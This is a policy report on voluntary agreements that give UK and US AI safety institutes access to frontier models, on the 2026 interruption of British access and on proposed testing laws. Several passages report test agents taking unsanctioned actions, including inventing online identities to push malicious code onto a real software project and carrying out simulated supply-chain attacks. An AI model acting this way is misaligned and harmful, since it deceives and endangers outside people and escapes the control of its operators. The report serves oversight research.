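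At his party's conference soon afterwards he sounded less interested, saying that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a technology lawyer, thought this overstated the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed work risks a lawsuit from the owners, but the law does not forbid training frontier models as such. Copyright law also does not help UK AISI, which needs to examine models that companies train abroad.

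Ministers say they will legislate if voluntary arrangements fail, but they have not said what would count as failure. A refusal by a major developer would be clear. It would be much harder to notice that a company had shown the institute a weaker version of its model or withheld an internal test result, because only the company would know. Even if UK AISI had complete access to every model and found a serious danger, the developer could still release the model without breaching the voluntary agreement.

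The threat of a law may help to keep companies cooperative, as Araujo and colleagues suggested of the first institutes. If so, ministers have reason to maintain the threat and less reason to legislate. But companies will take the threat less seriously each year that no bill appears. On 30 November, Burnham warned that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point and announced a cabinet committee on AI and an attempt to reach an international agreement in 2027. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help in evaluating their models. Downing Street's account of his remarks does not mention a bill.

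## What voluntary agreements give the institutes

Burnham could only offer UK AISI's help, because the companies decide whether to accept it. They have accepted it mostly through memoranda of understanding, short documents in which two parties state what they intend to do together. The British government has published its memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while the American government described its agreements in press releases.

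### Who signs and what they promise

A minister signs the British memoranda, because UK AISI has no legal personality. Peter Kyle and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the first on 13 February 2025. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agree to continue their joint research with the institute into what AI systems can do and the security risks they pose. The memorandum does not mention access to models before release. OpenAI committed itself to even less. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute.

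Only Google DeepMind promised access, agreeing in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) to give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The memorandum runs for 36 months, but it does not define "priority" or require access before release. According to the AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, a separate research memorandum covers shared data, joint publications and work on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

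The memoranda are a poor guide to practice. Anthropic's does not mention early access, but according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that UK AISI was one of a handful of organisations that had access to Mythos and Fable before their release. Most of each memorandum covers other subjects, such as AI in public services. The parties must settle the practical terms of a test elsewhere, presumably in agreements like the ones Clifford called "hugely complex" in 2023.

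The American agreements are more explicit about timing. In August 2024 the US institute signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says they set up a framework for the institute to get access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". The institute and the companies would also study how to evaluate models, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

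CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and renegotiated the older ones to reflect Lutnick's instructions. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements allow testing in classified settings, although Lutnick had tasked the centre with leading unclassified evaluations. Later that month the Department of Commerce removed a section about the new agreements from its website without explanation, Transformer reported.

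| Agreement | Date | What the public text says about access | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US with Anthropic and OpenAI | August 2024, later renegotiated | Major new models, before and after release | Not binding |
| UK with Anthropic | February 2025 | Nothing; joint research continues | Expressly not binding |
| UK with OpenAI | July 2025 | Nothing firm; possible sharing of technical information | Expressly not binding |
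| UK with Google DeepMind | December 2025 | "Priority technical access" to frontier models | Expressly not binding |
| US with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | May 2026 | Evaluation before and after release | Voluntary |

### What a court could enforce

Under English law an agreement is a contract only if the parties intend it to have legal effect, and all three British memoranda rule that out. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the first American memoranda as non-binding too. According to The Next Web, the agreements of May 2026 have no basis in statute and do not let the government block a release. Neither government could use these documents to force a company to hand over its next model.

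The testers' obligations are firmer than the developers'. The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose, without legal authority, trade secrets they learn in their work. English courts can act against someone who misuses information received in confidence, even without a contract. The British memoranda also allow for separate binding agreements, most likely on confidentiality. A developer could therefore probably go to court over a leak, although an institute has no such recourse if a developer refuses to cooperate.

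Developers also decide what to send the institutes, when to send it and what to do with the results, so NIST says only that the American agreements drive "voluntary product improvements".

### What testers get to see

Developers often give the institutes access that no customer gets. NIST reports that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. This helps testers because a model that refuses a dangerous question may still be able to answer it, and testers who see only the refusal cannot tell what would happen if someone bypassed the safeguards.

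In July 2026, UK AISI used this kind of access to test agents powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents could use the internet and ran without the companies' filters against hacking. The institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Agents running on Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and tried to persuade a volunteer on a real software project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, and the institute found no harm.

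Ordinary customers do not use the models under these conditions, so the results are weak evidence about everyday risk. But without the companies' help, the institute could hardly have learned how the agents behave when the filters are off. The tests also carried a risk, because agents under government supervision contacted people who had not agreed to take part.

### Access in the other five countries

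The known facts about the other five institutes mostly fit Narayan's claim that only Britain and the United States get early access to closed models from all three leading developers.

Anthropic and the Japanese institute signed a memorandum of cooperation on evaluation methods and AI trends in October 2025, but in June 2026 the Japanese government's draft plan still described access to the newest models as a goal. Singapore's agreement with Anthropic provides for technical exchanges on evaluation, which may or may not include an unreleased model. In France, the head of Inria was still explaining in November 2026 how researchers might persuade developers to share information.

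The Canadian institute may learn about frontier models through its government's agreement to exchange information with Britain, without having its own access to the models. South Korea's position is the least clear, but its institute has only about six people doing technical evaluations and could make only limited use of early access.

None of this rules out private arrangements. All five institutes can also test public models, and they don't have to build their own testing tools. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several national institutes use Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software.

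### Counting the evaluations

The figure most often given for CAISI's output, "more than 40" evaluations, comes from NIST's own press release of 5 May 2026. It counts evaluations, not models, and NIST does not say whether testing one model for hacking and again for biology counts once or twice. The figure appears to include work done both before and after models were released, and some of the models were still unreleased at the time.

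Narayan told Parliament on 28 April 2026 that UK AISI had tested over 30 models from leading companies, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page on a website that republishes parliamentary records. He had given the same figure in a written answer on 28 October 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The institute kept testing new models in between, so the figure was probably out of date by April. It has since tested others, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which it was evaluating in October, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

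The British total also counts models tested before and after release together, so it cannot show how often models are tested before release. In January 2026, an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their latest models. Narayan declined to give a "running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities, as Parallel Parliament records.

The number of problems fixed would be a better measure. In March another MP asked whether the memoranda came with specific, measurable deliverables. Narayan named none but gave examples, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed "dozens" of vulnerabilities that the institute helped to find before they released their models (Parallel Parliament).

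The companies' own documents give this some support. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI, the American centre. The comparison may be unfair to CAISI, because its work for the companies might not appear in these reports. "Dozens" is also hard to interpret without knowing how serious the flaws were or how many the companies did not fix.

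### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

UK AISI's best-known test shows how early access lets an institute check a company's claims about its own model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said that it was too dangerous for general release. Companies have an interest in describing their products as uniquely powerful, so an outside check was useful. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out in *That Mythos moment* that UK AISI was well placed to make one, because it had run the same kinds of cyber test since 2023 and could compare Mythos with earlier models.

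The law firm says that the AI Security Institute had early access. The institute's own account, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, does not include when that access began, how long it lasted or which safeguards were active.

The researchers began with short puzzles, in which a model must find a weakness in a computer system and exploit it to reach a hidden piece of text. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. But a real attacker has to combine many skills over hours or days, and the puzzles test them one at a time.

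To get closer to that, the institute had built a simulated company network and divided an attack on it into 32 steps, from first exploration to full control. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish. The researchers gave the model access to the network, told it to attack, and limited how much text it could process in each attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6.

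Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. By the usual statistical calculation, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The important finding was that the attack is possible, and that does not depend on the rate.

The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones, because no one was defending it and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation involving industrial equipment, although it got stuck in the ordinary office systems before properly reaching the industrial part.

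A month later the institute tested a newer version of the model. According to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), it completed the first simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the second, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on the first could easily be chance, and the success on the second is better evidence of improvement.

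It is less clear what Anthropic did with the April findings. The company restricted the model when announcing it, before the institute published its results. Anthropic may have learned the results privately beforehand, but its own tests had also found serious capabilities, so it could have made the same decision without the institute. The published report advises organisations that might be attacked on measures such as installing security updates and controlling access to their systems. It does not mention any change that Anthropic made to the model.

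This evaluation therefore most clearly benefited businesses and officials outside the company. They got an independent estimate of what the model could do, with its limits stated, when most of them could not use the model themselves.

### Why developers agree

Companies most readily cite expertise as their reason for working with the institutes. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) write for Google DeepMind that outside partnerships are an important part of how the company tests its models for risks. Google DeepMind also uses private testers, including Apollo Research and Dreadnode, so it does not depend on governments for all its outside testing. But CAISI can bring in evaluators from other parts of the American government, whose help a developer cannot easily buy.

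A good relationship with an institute may also improve a company's reputation. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how both OpenAI and Anthropic publicised their work with UK AISI and CAISI in autumn 2025. Customers or investors may be reassured to read that government scientists examined a model, even if the scientists did not certify it.

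The British memoranda cover both safety research and plans to use the companies' products in public services. Narayan's March answer listed an assistant that Anthropic was developing for the government's website and OpenAI's work with the Ministry of Justice. Google's memorandum says that taking part will neither help nor harm the company when it bids for contracts. The other two say only that the memorandum does not prejudice future procurement decisions. These clauses are sensible, but a minister who wants a company's investment, products and unreleased models may find it awkward to criticise the company over one of them.

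Companies may also hope to avoid regulation. The first American agreements came in the week that California's legislature passed a bill requiring safety measures from frontier developers, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) included the bill as context. OpenAI opposed the bill, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the agreement with the US institute, writing that it was important for such testing to happen at the national level. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill a month later, though he gave other reasons.

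The second round of agreements, in May 2026, followed a similar pattern. The Next Web attributes them to alarm over Mythos and the prospect of an executive order that would formalise government review. The order came in June and compliance was voluntary, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine asked whether officials would use early access to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions.

This evidence is based on timing, and the companies might have signed anyway. If the threat of regulation led them to sign, the agreements also weaken that threat, as Narayan's defence of the voluntary system showed.

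### Where access fell short

The agreements took time to produce any access. In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not yet let the British institute test a model before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the site that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". That spring the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, wrote more positively of "real engagement" from leading companies, but the only early test it mentioned was of a single frontier model.

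Google DeepMind has worked with UK AISI since November 2023 but has not consistently given it access to models before release. The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. In August it told TIME magazine that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its international commitments. Google DeepMind gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 later that year.

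Access before public release can also come too late. AI companies often let staff use a new model for weeks before release, and some of the risks that institutes study, such as a model evading its developer's control, could arise then. *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), part of a survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, asked developers whether outsiders had finished their safety tests before the model went into broad internal use. One developer answered that the tests were finished only afterwards, and another that they were finished before.

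Some complaints about the institutes concern their remit more than their access. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told Narayan that UK AISI's pre-release analysis had not stopped xAI's Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. It is unclear whether the institute tested Grok before release, and in any case its tests concentrate on other dangers, such as hacking and biological weapons.

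The public often does not learn what the institutes find. UK AISI aims to publish "where possible", and CAISI has been unable to publish its assessments since June 2026. The agreements can also fail for reasons unrelated to the institute or the developer. In September 2026, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two companies were holding new models back from UK AISI.

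### Do companies keep voluntary promises?

The detailed terms of most access agreements are not public, so only the institutes and the companies can check them. Researchers have instead studied broader promises that companies made in public.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) is the most systematic attempt to measure compliance. It uses a detailed rubric to score sixteen companies' public disclosures against the eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies, starting in 2023. One of the commitments was to have models tested before release, including by outsiders. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

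These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company might protect its weights well and not say so, partly because describing the defences would help a thief. Still, the low average shows that outsiders could not confirm compliance with about half of the companies' commitments.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. In July 2025 an MP asked how the British government would make sure that the signatories kept their word. The minister, Feryal Clark, answered that the government expected them to "stand by their agreements" and that UK AISI was discussing the frameworks with all the major developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By December 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had counted twelve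 companies with a framework of this kind.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies' safety practices in general, not whether they kept particular promises. It gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The grades reflect a campaign group's view of what companies ought to do. Still, xAI's grade is a useful caution, because the company had signed its testing agreement with CAISI two months earlier. Mistral, which came last, was one of the original signatories at Seoul.

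Companies promised little about outside testing in the Seoul commitments. They agreed to consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", including evaluations by their home governments, which for most of the leading developers means the US government.

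## British access to American models in September and October 2026

By the summer of 2026 UK AISI was testing the leading American models before release, and ministers cited this as proof that a voluntary system worked. In September Anthropic kept a new model from the institute, and the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back others.

### Mythos 5.1 and the letter to Parliament

On 1 September Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5.1 for general sale and Mythos 5.1 only for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic wrote in its announcement that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" (quoted in Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). The company said it was working with the US government to bring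 in more partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible.

Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 for pre-release testing. The Financial Times first reported this about a week later. It also reported that Anthropic had given comparable American organisations access, and that British officials feared American AI companies were becoming protectionist, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public reason for its decision. It did not explain the decision to the institute either, according to *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg article carried by NDTV Profit.

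The Financial Times called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. That can't be quite right, because Google DeepMind shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it in 2025. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* makes a narrower claim, that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. This is true only for the period after Anthropic began sharing its models, which it had not yet done in April 2024. It was new for a company that had been sharing its most capable models to stop.

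Like Britain, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not have Mythos 5.1, as The Next Web noted. ENISA began testing the older Mythos 5 that same week, after months of talks.

Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, was already under pressure from Parliament. On 7 September, Liam Byrne, the chair of the Business and Trade Committee, wrote to him to complain about the long wait for a meeting. UK Parliament published the letter, which does not mention Mythos.

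In a letter to Byrne the same month, De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the time of the release that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", as quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. He added that the institute talked daily with companies, including Anthropic. Mint reported that he also wrote that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and that its "trusted relationships" let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

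De Zoete's careful statement that the institute tests "a range" of models would be true even if the institute missed an important one. He also said who lacked Mythos 5.1 but not why. His example was a good one, though, because the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) confirms that the institute tested Astra before its public release and with OpenAI's filters against hacking turned off, a form ordinary customers don't get. OpenAI released Astra in the same week that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which the institute had not seen.

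The institute was close to both companies, so trusted relationships do not explain that difference. Anthropic also seems to have wanted Britain to have its models. Teresa Carlson, its new head of public-sector work, told a cybersecurity conference in September that the company's goal was for the US government and "our five eye community" to have all its tools. The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was on stage with her. She added that Anthropic had worked very closely with the White House to release its models as fast as it could, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*.

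### The White House's request

A more likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan.

The report came at an embarrassing time for Andy Burnham, who had met Donald Trump in New York two days earlier. Burnham was there for a trip to the United Nations, which he used to promote UK AISI as a leader in AI safety. Trump dismissed the idea of worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", Business Standard reported.

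A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The concern is reasonable for a model that is good at finding software flaws, because American agencies may want to repair their own systems before more people can use it. The official also said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That is harder to reconcile with British access to GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier, and Bloomberg described the request as a change of policy. Both accounts could be right if American officials had always had first access to new models but had finished with earlier ones soon enough for the British to get access too.

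The request fits how the administration had begun to manage releases that summer. Under Trump's June order, participating developers and officials together choose the "trusted partners" for a powerful new model. In August CNBC reported that officials were deciding which organisations could use the most advanced models of both companies, although the White House still called participation voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. OpenAI had accepted a similar request in June to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). By September American officials were probably treating UK AISI as another partner that needed their approval.

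Neither company publicly accepted or rejected the request. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, because it had not given the institute Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* later presented the request as the reason Anthropic withheld the model. It probably was, because Anthropic had mentioned coordinating access with the US government in its announcement. But the public accounts do not establish when the White House made the request, so Anthropic may have acted before receiving it.

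It is also unclear which other models the request covered. Kelly took it to cover Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. He counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month, but neither company had confirmed that it was keeping those models from the institute. If Kelly is right, the request protected American systems less than the official suggested, since the models were already on their way to customers. UK AISI could presumably have used the launched versions as a customer, but it would have lost access before the launch and access to any versions without safeguards, the main things it gets from its agreements.

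The British government said in a statement that UK AISI "continues to work closely with the US government" and with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. It did not criticise anyone. Officials played down the likely effect, according to Business Standard.

### How long the interruption lasted

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026).

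The next day, Narayan said in a speech at Imperial College London that UK AISI was now evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He credited this to several weeks of talks with the US government and the companies, some at the United Nations and some at Dumfries House in Scotland, where King Charles had gathered leading AI developers.

Narayan said the government had been working to "retain" access, while Bloomberg called the outcome a reversal. The Indian Express pointed out that ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Narayan named only one of the models under evaluation, and it is made by Google, which Politico had not included among the companies that received the White House's request. His example was therefore evidence that Google was cooperating, but not that Anthropic or OpenAI had started sharing new models again.

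Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which matches the interval between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The request must have been made before the first report. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 40 days before the Telegraph's story, without showing it to the institute.

The interruption may never have ended for that model, because there is no public confirmation that UK AISI ever received it. On 23 October the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), a study of why an agent running on Anthropic's older Mythos 5 had tried to plant malicious code during the institute's tests in July. The paper mentions that Anthropic did its own analysis of the same behaviour, so the two were still working on a common problem. But a study of the July incident would have used the older model anyway, so it does not show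 whether the institute had the newer one.

The institute's access to OpenAI's models is clearer. On 1 December the AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers a newer OpenAI model that it tested with the safeguards against hacking disabled. It could hardly have done so without OpenAI's help. The institute plans to run the same test on other companies' models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

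### Why Britain had no remedy

Nobody has shown that Anthropic or OpenAI broke an agreement. Neither company's memorandum with the British government is binding or promises access before release. The companies may have promised more in private documents, but no one has claimed that they did.

A court could not have helped Britain either. UK AISI had no legal right to see the models, so it could not sue Anthropic. The White House had made a request, not an order, so there was no obvious American decision to challenge. An Anthropic customer had been able to sue over the Department of Commerce's export-control letter in June because that letter imposed a legal requirement. A company can legally refuse an informal request, but Anthropic had needed to take two of its models offline because of the department's letter three months earlier, and had good reason not to refuse.

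British ministers had mostly prepared for companies that were reluctant to share their models. UK AISI's expertise and Narayan's hints at binding rules both give companies a reason to cooperate, but they are much less useful when a developer may be willing to share a model and its own government asks it to wait. For the same reason, it is uncertain whether a British law would have changed the outcome.

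The institute's success may even have made it look like a rival. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argues that the American government increasingly treats its country's lead in AI as a security asset. On this view, a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. No American official is known to have given this reason, but it fits Trump's hostility to global regulation.

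### Whether the access is secure

Officials credit good relationships with solving the problem, and the timing gives this view some support. Britain got an answer less than three weeks after the request became public, far faster than a bill or a lawsuit would have been. The institute also kept access to at least some models throughout.

Later access cannot make up for a missed pre-release test. If the institute had found a flaw in Mythos 5.1 in August, Anthropic could have fixed it before any partner used the model. Access in October would have been useful for research but too late for such a fix. A minister also had to lobby for access the institute had been getting routinely, which was too much effort for the result.

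Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that UK AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI. If American reviewers always go first, UK AISI, which has more researchers, would have less time with each model. The public might also learn less, because the administration has stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

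Other critics doubted the whole arrangement. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute which relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". McBride thought it "unserious" to base any British AI strategy on UK AISI for more than another two years. The American lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain might get earlier access if it regulated online speech less heavily. He was speaking only for himself, but an American administration could set such a condition because it has no obligation to give Britain access.

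Cavanaugh and Camilleri also think that Britain can no longer take its access for granted, but they want the institute to depend on it less. They suggest that it help build a British industry of private AI testers and do more research on neglected problems, such as how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. Ministers could widen the institute's remit this way without legislation. The wider remit would give it useful work if access were interrupted again, though private testers would have the same difficulty getting access to unreleased American models.

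When Bloomberg asked Narayan how durable the arrangement was, he conceded part of the critics' case, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest generation of models, but he announced no American commitment about the generation after that.

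## Proposals to put the institutes or their access into law

Narayan had to negotiate because no law entitled UK AISI to see a model. By the end of November 2026, American and British legislators had proposed several laws on testing. Two American bills would write CAISI into statute but leave testing voluntary. Others would require developers to have their models checked, mostly by someone other than CAISI. In Britain, a Commons committee wants a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, that could block a model's release.

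| Proposal | Who would check models | Would developers have to cooperate? | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (US Senate) | CAISI | No | Reintroduced, February 2026 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (US House) | CAISI | No | Approved in committee, June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act (US House) | CAISI and licensed private auditors | Yes, with the auditors | Draft, June 2026 |
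| FRONTIER Act (US House) | Private auditors and verifiers | Yes, if they are large enough | In committee; a sponsor is rewriting it |
| American AI Security Act (US House) | National Security Agency | Yes | Introduced, November 2026 |
| AI Safety and Security Bill (UK) | Independent evaluators | Yes | Recommended by a committee, November 2026 |

### Writing CAISI into law

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, first tried to write the American institute into law in April 2024, with the Future of AI Innovation Act. The Senate commerce committee approved the bill that July, but the full Senate never voted on it and it lapsed when that Congress ended. The two senators reintroduced it on 26 February 2026. Young's office said in *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026) that the new version reflects Trump's AI Action Plan and the "pro-innovation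 rebranding" of the institute as CAISI.

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* would give NIST 90 days to establish a centre that in practice already exists as CAISI. The centre's seventeen functions include supporting attacks on AI systems to find their flaws and listing occupations that need more training. It would assess AI systems using "publicly available or voluntarily provided information", and its director would gain no new enforcement power. Only the centre and the developer could see information the developer marked as confidential, although the centre could share anonymised totals. Read literally, this rule would stop CAISI from showing a developer's confidential information to the NSA or UK AISI.

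The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, fits the centre's present work better. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 18 June, and the House science committee approved it unanimously a week later. The American Institute of Physics' *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* lists no action since then.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would keep the centre inside NIST and have it offer developers voluntary agreements for classified and unclassified tests. Some provisions would help with the centre's recent troubles. The White House would have to include the director whenever it brought agencies together on AI policy, and the director could send findings straight to the National Security Council and publish any evaluation. But the commerce secretary would appoint the director, with no fixed term, so a secretary who wanted findings withheld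 could choose someone willing to withhold them.

Obernolte's bill also responds to developers' fear that governments will use what they tell a tester against them. It would bar federal, state and local governments from using information that a developer gave CAISI to regulate the activity that the information concerned. If a company told CAISI about a flaw in its safeguards, California could probably not rely on that disclosure to impose a new duty on the company. It is less clear whether the ban covers what CAISI discovers through its own tests. If it does, CAISI could find a serious danger and the rest of the government would be unable to act on the finding.

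The bill authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the ceiling for 2026, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Roll Call reported that Obernolte called his own figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap of 15 specially hired experts.

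The section would expire five years after enactment. The centre would then depend on the commerce secretary's decision again, unless Congress renewed the law. The administration has changed the centre's name twice, and the law would also settle the name, but the June text uses two different ones.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a blueprint that OpenAI published in June. OpenAI proposed to strengthen CAISI, copy the main state laws on frontier models into federal law and then stop states from adding their own. Developers would gain a single set of rules and deal mainly with one government tester.

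### Compulsory audits and a new office

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, went further in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft they published in early June. The draft would override state laws on AI development for three years, Allison Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call reported. They took text from Cantwell and Young's bill to codify CAISI, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

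The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would make CAISI partly a regulator. The centre would analyse reports from audits of frontier developers, a new source of information for it. It would also license the auditors and receive the developers' accident reports, and each violation could cost a developer $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

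Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the two sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would instead give those jobs to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules, license the private verifiers and receive the incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) does not mention CAISI, which would presumably go on testing models by agreement.

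The duties would grow with a developer's size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report when releasing it, and report critical safety incidents. A developer that over three years had taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. If it had taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion, it would also need a licensed verifier who could see its unredacted records at any time.

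The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that a verifier would have a harder job than an auditor. An auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, while a verifier judges whether the company's safety practices are adequate.

If a verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. The bill defines such a risk, roughly, as a present or impending danger that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days at first and then for 90 days at a time. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order.

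This is fairly close to the process Anthropic asked for after the Department of Commerce's letter of 12 June. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through such an order. But Lutnick's letter relied partly on the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models, and a future secretary could argue that this risk is a different ground.

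The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for the office that would run its system largely through a definition, which adds only that the commerce secretary appoints the Under Secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes this. The Under Secretary could also raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so if dangerous models came to need less computing, only Congress could bring them back under the rules.

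### Compulsory testing by the NSA

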